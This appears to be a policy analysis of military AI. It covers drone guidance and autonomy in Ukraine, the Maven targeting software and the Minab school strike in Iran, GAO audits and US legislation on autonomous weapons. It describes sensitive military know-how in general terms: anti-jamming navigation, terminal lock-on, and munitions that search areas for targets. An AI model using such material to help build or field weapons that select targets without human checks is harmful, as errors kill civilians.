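According to the best-known estimate, terminal guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The estimate comes from the same CSIS study, which bases it on agreement among several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing similar missions with and without the software.

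How much the software improves the success rate depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent with the software would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots achieve, rather than the three to four times given in the study's summary. New pilots, who can learn to use the software in a day or less, may therefore get much of the benefit.

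The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before their pilots can lock on to anything, and hits targets with 45 of the other 60, its success rate is 75 per cent from lock-on but 45 per cent from launch. A soldier could honestly quote either number. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The software can usually bring a drone to a tank but cannot reliably strike the weakest part of its armour.

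The study reports that units with the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same claim as the success rates, so it adds little separate evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones per hit on average, which is 8.3 at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

Other evidence has more serious gaps. Manufacturers have an incentive to overstate what their products can do. Military units mostly publish videos of successful strikes, and viewers usually cannot tell whether a pilot or software steered the weapon in the last few seconds. Interviews by outside researchers are better because the researchers can compare users' and manufacturers' accounts, but they still depend on people's memories and candour.

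The Ukrainian military's purchases are some independent evidence that AI guidance works. In 2024 it ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of its total. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the military wanted at least half of that year's drones to have it. It is unclear whether the military reached this share, but by mid-2026 CSIS described target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. An army short of money would probably not expand its use of something that did not work, though this is little evidence of how well it works.

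There seems to be no newer public data for this comparison. The closest figure from 2026 is much lower, but it concerns a harder task. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center as saying that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The software appears to be good at following targets that a person has found, but considerably worse at finding them itself.

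### Drones built for a war without jamming

The X2, an older reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio, depended on a clear radio spectrum. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range because it used fixed frequencies. Skydio had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. Skydio told CSIS that its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that resists jamming and navigates without satellites.

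The successor works out its position from camera images of the ground. At first this method was reliable only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked up too few distinct features from higher up. Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres, which is far more useful for a scout that has to stay out of sight. The method could still have trouble over snow or water, which have few distinct features.

In 2024, Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT drone at a Ukrainian range, where the aircraft kept working while seven powerful jammers operated at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Testing the drone against jamming before using it in combat was sensible, but this was a single mission with the company's engineers in support.

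Planners provide the structure for long-range attack drones. Ukrainian drones that fly deep into Russia follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and some compare camera images with stored satellite images. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One Lyutyi operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, covering the target, the air defences and the minute-by-minute timing. Operators still fly the final approach mainly by hand, even when the target is over 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how operators keep in contact with the drones at that distance.

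### Weapons that search an area

Of the weapons that find their own targets, those that home in on air-defence radars have the most structured task. The Israeli Harpy can search for hours, but it looks only for particular radio signals. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, and engineers can store the signals in advance. The enemy can switch the radar off to avoid being found, but then cannot use it.

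These weapons still detect only the signal, so in the earlier example they would not detect the clinic beside the radar. Michael Horowitz made the same point to Schneider about radar-seeking missiles in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

Horowitz also described a munition that flies to an area, compares each object it detects with images of a particular tank, and attacks the first match. Recognising a tank from images is much harder than recognising a radar signal. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, such as inflatable tanks, and fog, snow or darkness can hide a tank from the camera. Russia and Ukraine also both operate Soviet-designed tanks, so even a perfect classifier for the T-72 could not distinguish a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one. A commander could make such a weapon safer by sending it only well behind the enemy's front line.

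The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module with some of these abilities. It recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from 1 kilometre away. According to CSIS, a user can also load a mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone without communications. The company trained the software on openly available data. Recognising a minivan does not show that it is a lawful target. The study found that Ukrainian forces left the decision to attack to people, so the module's ability to search a zone is not evidence that they routinely use it.

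Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured examples in 2025 and reported that they could search for and select targets themselves. The parts and software in a wreck can show what a drone is able to do, but seldom what it did on a given flight, and the agency is not a neutral source because Ukraine is at war with Russia. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later refers to Russia fielding such systems, but it also states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. These statements could be consistent if the V2U can find and attack a target alone but cannot plan a whole mission. Public evidence does not show how many of its attacks took place without an operator, or how many hit the wrong target.

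### The Libya episode

Commentators often cite an episode in Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon killed people. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones to hunt down retreating troops of their opponent, Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, among the weapons and said it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

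The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It mentioned the drone in the same sentence as other armed aircraft, which may have caused the casualties. It also did not show that any Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets at the time, and the manufacturer later said that the drone needed an operator to select targets. Wreckage supports the claim that the drone was in Libya, but a quadcopter looks the same whether a person or software chose its target. The episode is therefore weak evidence of autonomous killing, though such a killing remains possible. Recorded settings or a flight log could show whether a person or software chose the target, but neither is public.

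### Interceptors, boats and ground robots

Both sides also use drones to attack other drones, which is a more structured task than searching for tanks. Civilian airliners have not flown over Ukraine since February 2022, and Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, according to CSIS. A fast object crossing the border at night is therefore very likely to be hostile. The Patriot crews in Iraq were in the opposite situation, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Ukraine's own drones are the main source of confusion. Debris from an interception can also fall on people below.

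By late September 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. This is a wartime figure for defences against one type of target, and it does not show how much software contributed. Jet drones are an example of how an enemy can change the conditions. They are much faster than the earlier propeller-driven drones, so an interceptor that could catch the old type may be too slow for the new one. Russia planned to spend about $12 billion on making more jet drones, according to the same article.

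Uncrewed boats and ground robots have less autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People remotely operated the robots, which cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ground robots now also carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. CSIS wrote in 2026 that uncrewed boats and ground robots still depended on a continuous link to an operator. Their success is good evidence that remote control can keep soldiers out of danger, but it is little evidence of how well machines choose targets.

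| Weapon | How it gets a target | Area and time | Protection for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot chooses on video | Last 1 to 2 km, about a minute or less | Pilot can look before locking on |
| Long-range attack drone | Planners choose a fixed site | One planned route | Planners' knowledge of the site |
| Anti-radar munition | Weapon recognises a signal | Search area, sometimes for hours | Choice of area before launch |
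| Munition that searches with a camera | Weapon recognises an object | Search area, limited by its fuel or battery | Choice of area and quality of the classifier |
| Interceptor drone | Defenders detect an incoming drone | Own airspace, usually minutes | No airliners, but people may be below |
| Armed boat or ground robot | Operator chooses remotely | As long as the link lasts | Operator can look before firing |

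### Whether jamming removes the human choice

Jamming will probably push both armies towards weapons that choose their own targets. If a drone loses its link before the pilot has found a target, it must search alone or the flight is wasted. This will happen more often as jammers reach further. The Fourth Law, one of the companies preparing for this, hopes that a pilot will eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map, and that the drone will then find a target, drop its bomb and return in radio silence.

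So far, though, jamming has mostly created a need for drones that can fly without a link, and there are ways to meet that need while a person still chooses the target. A pilot can lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed area. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a mode that only holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area and the pilot takes over again. Both sides also fly drones that trail kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, although Horowitz noted that somebody can cut it.

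Most evidence of actual use suggests that people still choose the targets. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in early 2025. A year later, the Ukrainian companies that spoke to Livingstone still had a person make the final decision to strike because the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, credits newer drones for Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines but considers the pilots decisive.

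Human choice therefore seems to have remained the norm on both sides until at least mid-2026, with the V2U as the most important possible exception. This is partly because software has been poor at finding camouflaged targets. If classifiers improve, armies that now keep a pilot for practical reasons may stop doing so. Ukraine also has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so a change could happen through software updates without any public decision.

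### Software that recommends targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. American staff planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). People approved the strikes, so Maven was a decision-support system and Directive 3000.09 did not apply to it.

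The main worry about such software is that it produces targets faster than people can check them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites reports of nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days, or about one every three minutes. That rate alone does not prove that checks were hasty, because about ten teams working around the clock could have spent half an hour on each target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. A Bloomberg investigation provides more direct evidence, reporting that Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly describes the software as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes.

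Reports disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it. No public record shows which suggestions came from Claude or how many of them officers rejected.

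### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Other counts are higher, some above 170.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had divided it from the military area for years, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. At least some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

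Reports describe several points at which somebody could have caught the error:

- An analyst had written a note about the changes, but investigators found that staff missed it and that the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder.
- The platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
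- Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

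In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and described it as a common kind of human mistake in war. Later reports also describe human error, but they give software a larger role. People failed to update the record, and the software then based a recommendation on it that some staff trusted too much. If CNN's sources are right, software also flagged the intelligence as out of date, and people overrode the warning.

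This failure resembled the concept shift described earlier, because the data were used outside the conditions in which they were valid. The coordinates in the database had not changed, but their correct label had changed from military base to school. Better object recognition would not have helped unless a person or program had compared the record with recent images. A slower human review might not have helped either because, as Semafor's sources pointed out, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

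The public does not know how Maven ranked the site, whether Claude processed its record, how long any person examined it, or whether the person who approved the strike saw an alert. All the detailed accounts depend on unnamed officials, who may want to protect their colleagues or the software. In July, KEYT reported that, according to lawmakers, an initial report was ready in April and Central Command had held it since. By late October the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor said when it would. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was an outsider's assessment.

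### Whether a person's approval is enough

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets. Horowitz has a similar concern about senior commanders. Soldiers who operate weapons have training and procedures that guard against overtrusting a machine, but these do not necessarily apply to a general reading a dashboard.

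The witnesses are right that time is part of the problem, but as in the Tornado shootdown, the person also needs information that the software did not use, such as a new satellite image or advice from someone who knows the town. The reports about Central Command also differ from the Israeli experiment described earlier, in which officers were reluctant to rely on a machine. The pressure of a real campaign may explain the difference, though accounts from an inquiry into one disaster cannot show how staff treated the other targets.

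According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and these figures concern recognising objects in images, which was not what went wrong in Minab.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate, as supporters of AI targeting argue it should. The rise in deaths after the military adopted AI is weak evidence that AI caused it, because a larger campaign kills more civilians whatever software it uses. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike for similar targets, with and without Maven. But those who claim a benefit should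 have to prove it, and they have published no such comparison.

Staff cuts make the effect of AI even harder to isolate. Lawfare argues that the Minab strike was the kind of mistake an earlier Pentagon programme was meant to prevent. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and directed them to use AI in that work. If it weakened this programme while speeding up targeting, the loss of staff could have contributed to the strike as much as the software did.

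Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old records with new images could catch the kind of error that led to the strike, but it would have to work from separate data. Officers would also have to stop when it raised an alert, and CNN reports that alerts already existed in Minab.

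## What audits and congressional oversight reveal

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, then seven years old. Most public evidence about whether the Pentagon follows its written procedures comes from auditors and laws Congress has passed to get information.

### The missing record of reviews and waivers

Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the absence of reviews. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with lethal force to need one, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did. At least two others are plausible. Experiments do not need the review, and in 2023 the most autonomous American programmes, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still experimental. Programme managers may also not have known how to start a review.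 Paul Scharre said the 2012 directive required one without making clear whom they should contact.

The number of reviews alone is not enough to determine whether the rule worked. The Pentagon would have reported no reviews if the rule had worked as intended, leading developers to avoid review by building weapons whose targets a person had to select. It would also have reported none if the rule had failed because developers wrongly classified autonomous weapons as exempt.

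The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. In January 2023 Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the department had told the group it could not comment on specific weapons. No public document appears to name a weapon that has passed or failed the review, or received a waiver. Reviews may well have taken place, because the 2023 revision gave programme managers a clear procedure.

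### Ten AI projects under audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broader review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. It covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy so that troops adopt them sooner. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for the programme, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

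GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the armed services, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Nine of the ten had set up bodies to oversee AI, or had begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.
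- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said that somebody would.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The answer about monitoring matters most for operating envelopes, because without monitoring, a military may learn only from an accident that a change in surroundings has made a model fail. The four teams that had found no risks may be a greater concern than those that had found some, since the latter had at least looked for them. This may not apply if the four teams' projects were at an early stage.

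Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. Czyz also said the tenets come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction, so a project that departs from them has not necessarily broken a rule. Weapons covered by Directive 3000.09 are held to stricter requirements, because the 2023 revision requires them to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the 2022 plan.

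In April 2026 the Pentagon's own records listed 29 of that plan's 64 tasks (45 per cent) as unfinished. The directive therefore requires weapon developers to follow a plan whose tools and processes are partly missing. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, gives two examples of the difficulties. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data or algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. That lack of information could make it hard to meet the directive's requirement that staff be able to audit a weapon's technology.

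The office in charge of this work is small. The Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time.

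GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the shortage of staff. The department agreed by email to do both. It had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR, and did not answer when asked for a date. The Pentagon has also been slow to act on earlier recommendations. GAO had asked for a timeline for defining which jobs belong to the AI workforce, and as of September 2025 the Pentagon had given no update.

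GAO did not choose the audit's ten projects at random, and it warns that the results do not represent the whole department. Most of the answers date from the summer of 2025, and they are officials' accounts of their projects, which may differ from what engineers did. The survey is good evidence that gaps exist, but it cannot show how common they are or whether any weapon is unsafe. The figures for staffing and unfinished tasks are stronger evidence because they describe the whole programme and come from the Pentagon.

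### Weapons testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, collect user feedback throughout, and maintain a digital twin, a computer model that engineers update to match the real product. The Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted them.

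The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, a recommendation that the Navy require a process for continuous user feedback. The Navy plans only to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their testing groups. All 13 were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the Air Force expected to revise their testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027.

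This report covers weapons in general, but the practices matter more for autonomous ones. A missile's design rarely changes after production begins, while engineers may retrain a drone's classifier every few weeks. A policy built around one large test near the end of development therefore suits the missile much better than the drone.

The Pentagon's independent test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost about half its staff since May 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46. He argued that a review had found redundant and non-essential work and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. Testing continues because the services run most tests themselves, but the office approves test plans for major weapons and reports independently to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the director also decides how thoroughly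 testers should examine a changed autonomous weapon. With half the staff, the office has to examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each. The further budget cut proposed this year would make this worse.

### What Congress is entitled to know

Congress has added a reporting requirement on autonomous weapons in each of the last three annual defence acts, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of each waiver. Two bills introduced in 2026 would go further.

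| Measure | What the Pentagon must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Congressional defence committees | Within 30 days |
| Defence act for 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any with a waiver | Congressional defence committees | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Defence act for 2026 | Each waiver, with its reason, weapon and expected duration | Congressional defence committees | Within 30 days |
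| Coons–Reed bill | How the Pentagon is administering the new review system | Congressional defence committees | By 31 January each year until 2037 |
| Coons–Reed bill | Planned use of a weapon that nobody continuously monitors | Congressional defence committees | 30 days before the weapon can be exempt |
| Schiff bill | Incidents, failures and unintended behaviour | Repository run by the chief tester | Continuing |

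The first three duties are law, so some members of Congress should know much more than the public. They should have received at least one annual report by now. If the Pentagon finished its update of the directive by the White House's deadline of 3 September, it also had to brief the committees by early October. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that a waiver granted in one year might not appear in later annual reports, even if it is still in force.

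Another part of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. Software for a new attack drone might have only 50 operators, so the act would not require the Pentagon to assess it, even though an error could kill people.

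### Two bills that would put the reviews into law

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It would also extend reviews to AI that is not part of a weapon, including decision-support software such as Maven. Each approval would expire after three years, a useful safeguard against small updates that add up to a large change. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need approval unless the bill exempted them.

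In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. The directive requires three officials to agree, but the bill would let the under secretary for research and engineering decide, and he or she would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. The under secretary is also responsible for developing new technology, and so has a reason to want it fielded. The bill would also exempt any supervised weapon that intercepts sudden or massed attacks by equipment, even if the weapon does not defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle.

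The bill's strictest provision concerns weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees. The weapon would be exempt from the bill's monitoring requirement only if no committee objected within 30 days. This would let Congress object before the weapon is used, whereas a waiver notice can arrive a month after the decision. Courts might reject this veto, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

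Senator Adam Schiff's bill of 8 June, S. 4697 (the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*), keeps three officials at each stage, unlike the Coons–Reed bill. It would also close two of the gaps in the directive. A supervised defensive weapon would lose its exemption if its engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials would have to certify that the weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians in clutter. For example, a gun moved from a desert base to one beside a town would then need the senior review. The bill would also restore the 2012 rule that an uncrewed weapon must not start selecting new targets when it loses communications.

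The Schiff bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This is sensible in principle because it would stop people from blaming the software. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general responsible for thousands of drones, who would have to review any attack on a target outside the authorised set. A junior officer who knows the area would often be a better judge and could respond sooner.

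Both bills also rely heavily on the chief tester's office. Schiff's bill would have it set standards, approve test plans and run the incident repository, and the Coons–Reed bill would make it responsible for testing every covered system. The office has 46 people and could not do this properly without more staff.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress's annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of these rules to become law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

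The Senate committee's draft is much more detailed and includes the duty to report incidents and the repository of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate's approach would bind the Pentagon more firmly, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The rules would also be harder to correct if they proved unsuitable. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that they expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them.

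Negotiators published the final text on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). It still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature at that point. The research title of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, a repository for testing, an alternative testing pathway, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats. No section heading in the procurement or research titles mentions a general policy on autonomous weapons. The Senate's rules could still appear in a later title, which is where Congress put last year's waiver provision.

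### Who oversees weapons after the reorganisation

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the Pentagon's drone efforts. The command would begin operating by 1 October 2027, under a timetable set in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's 2026 changes also include a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

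Neither the command nor the manager is among the officials who approve autonomous weapons under the 2023 directive, so the senior review would formally stay the same, but the decisions that come before it could change. If one manager, rather than each service, decided which weapons need review and which updates are substantial, the manager could apply the same standard to all of them and spot faults that several drones share. The manager would also be under pressure to deliver drones quickly, however, and a lenient interpretation of the directive would affect every programme.

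An earlier change may have made oversight less independent. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Responsible AI work, used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Since August 2025, the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. A warning about a risky project now has to go through the official in charge of developing new technology.

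### Whether a supplier may set limits

A supplier can also try to restrict how the military uses its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing in part that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. It holds that elected leaders and commanders, not a contractor, should decide among lawful uses, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit them. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.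 Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The government has a good argument that a company cannot see enough of a mission to judge it. But a supplier often knows best where its model fails, and the military needs that knowledge to set an operating envelope, whoever decides how the model is used.

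### Whether reviews are too slow

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, calling staff and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable". He said military AI would be a race in which moving too slowly posed a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This argument is serious because jammers and drones in Ukraine change within months, so a weapon that waits a year for approval may be obsolete when it arrives. Soldiers can also die because a better weapon was late, and accident investigators will not count those deaths.

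There is little evidence, though, that the senior review causes such delays. It cannot have held up any weapon before the 2019 statement, because no weapon had gone through it. The belief that autonomous weapons were forbidden may have discouraged some developers, but clearer instructions would correct that without removing the review. The Pentagon has not published how long any review has taken since the 2019 statement, so outsiders cannot compare the delay with the time programmes lose to funding, contracts or faulty software.

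Late testing is a better-documented cause of delay. GAO notes that weapons programmes have blamed some of their delays on problems found in testing. A fault that testers find in an early prototype may take a few weeks to fix, while the same fault found after production starts can mean changing hundreds of drones. GAO recommended earlier and more frequent testing so that weapons would arrive sooner. More testing can therefore save time overall if there are enough testers and they start early.

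The opposite worry, that weapons are being fielded faster than they are tested, has more support. The Pentagon set faster timelines for AI in January 2026, after halving its test office and while most of its Responsible AI posts were empty. An organisation that wants to field weapons faster would normally add testers. The Pentagon's revised testing policies are due between late 2026 and the end of 2027, and the standard assessments of its major AI systems by 2028. None of this proves that a particular weapon is unsafe, and a small team with good automated tools may test more than a large one did ten years ago.

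A reasonable compromise would match the review to the risk. Officials could approve a supervised interceptor over open sea within days and spend longer on a drone that searches for vehicles near villages. The directive's exemptions already roughly do this. A time limit on each review would also address much of the complaint about speed, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

### What secrecy hides

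Outsiders cannot see how officials word their approvals, how often a weapon's classifier makes mistakes, how testers simulated the enemy, or which updates a service judged too minor for review. Even the waiver notices, which must be unclassified, go to committees that need not publish them. Outsiders therefore have to judge the procedure mostly by its text, staffing and failures.

Much of this secrecy is justified, because details of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. But publishing how many weapons are reviewed, approved, rejected and waived each year would hardly help an enemy defeat any of them. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed one such figure, which was zero.
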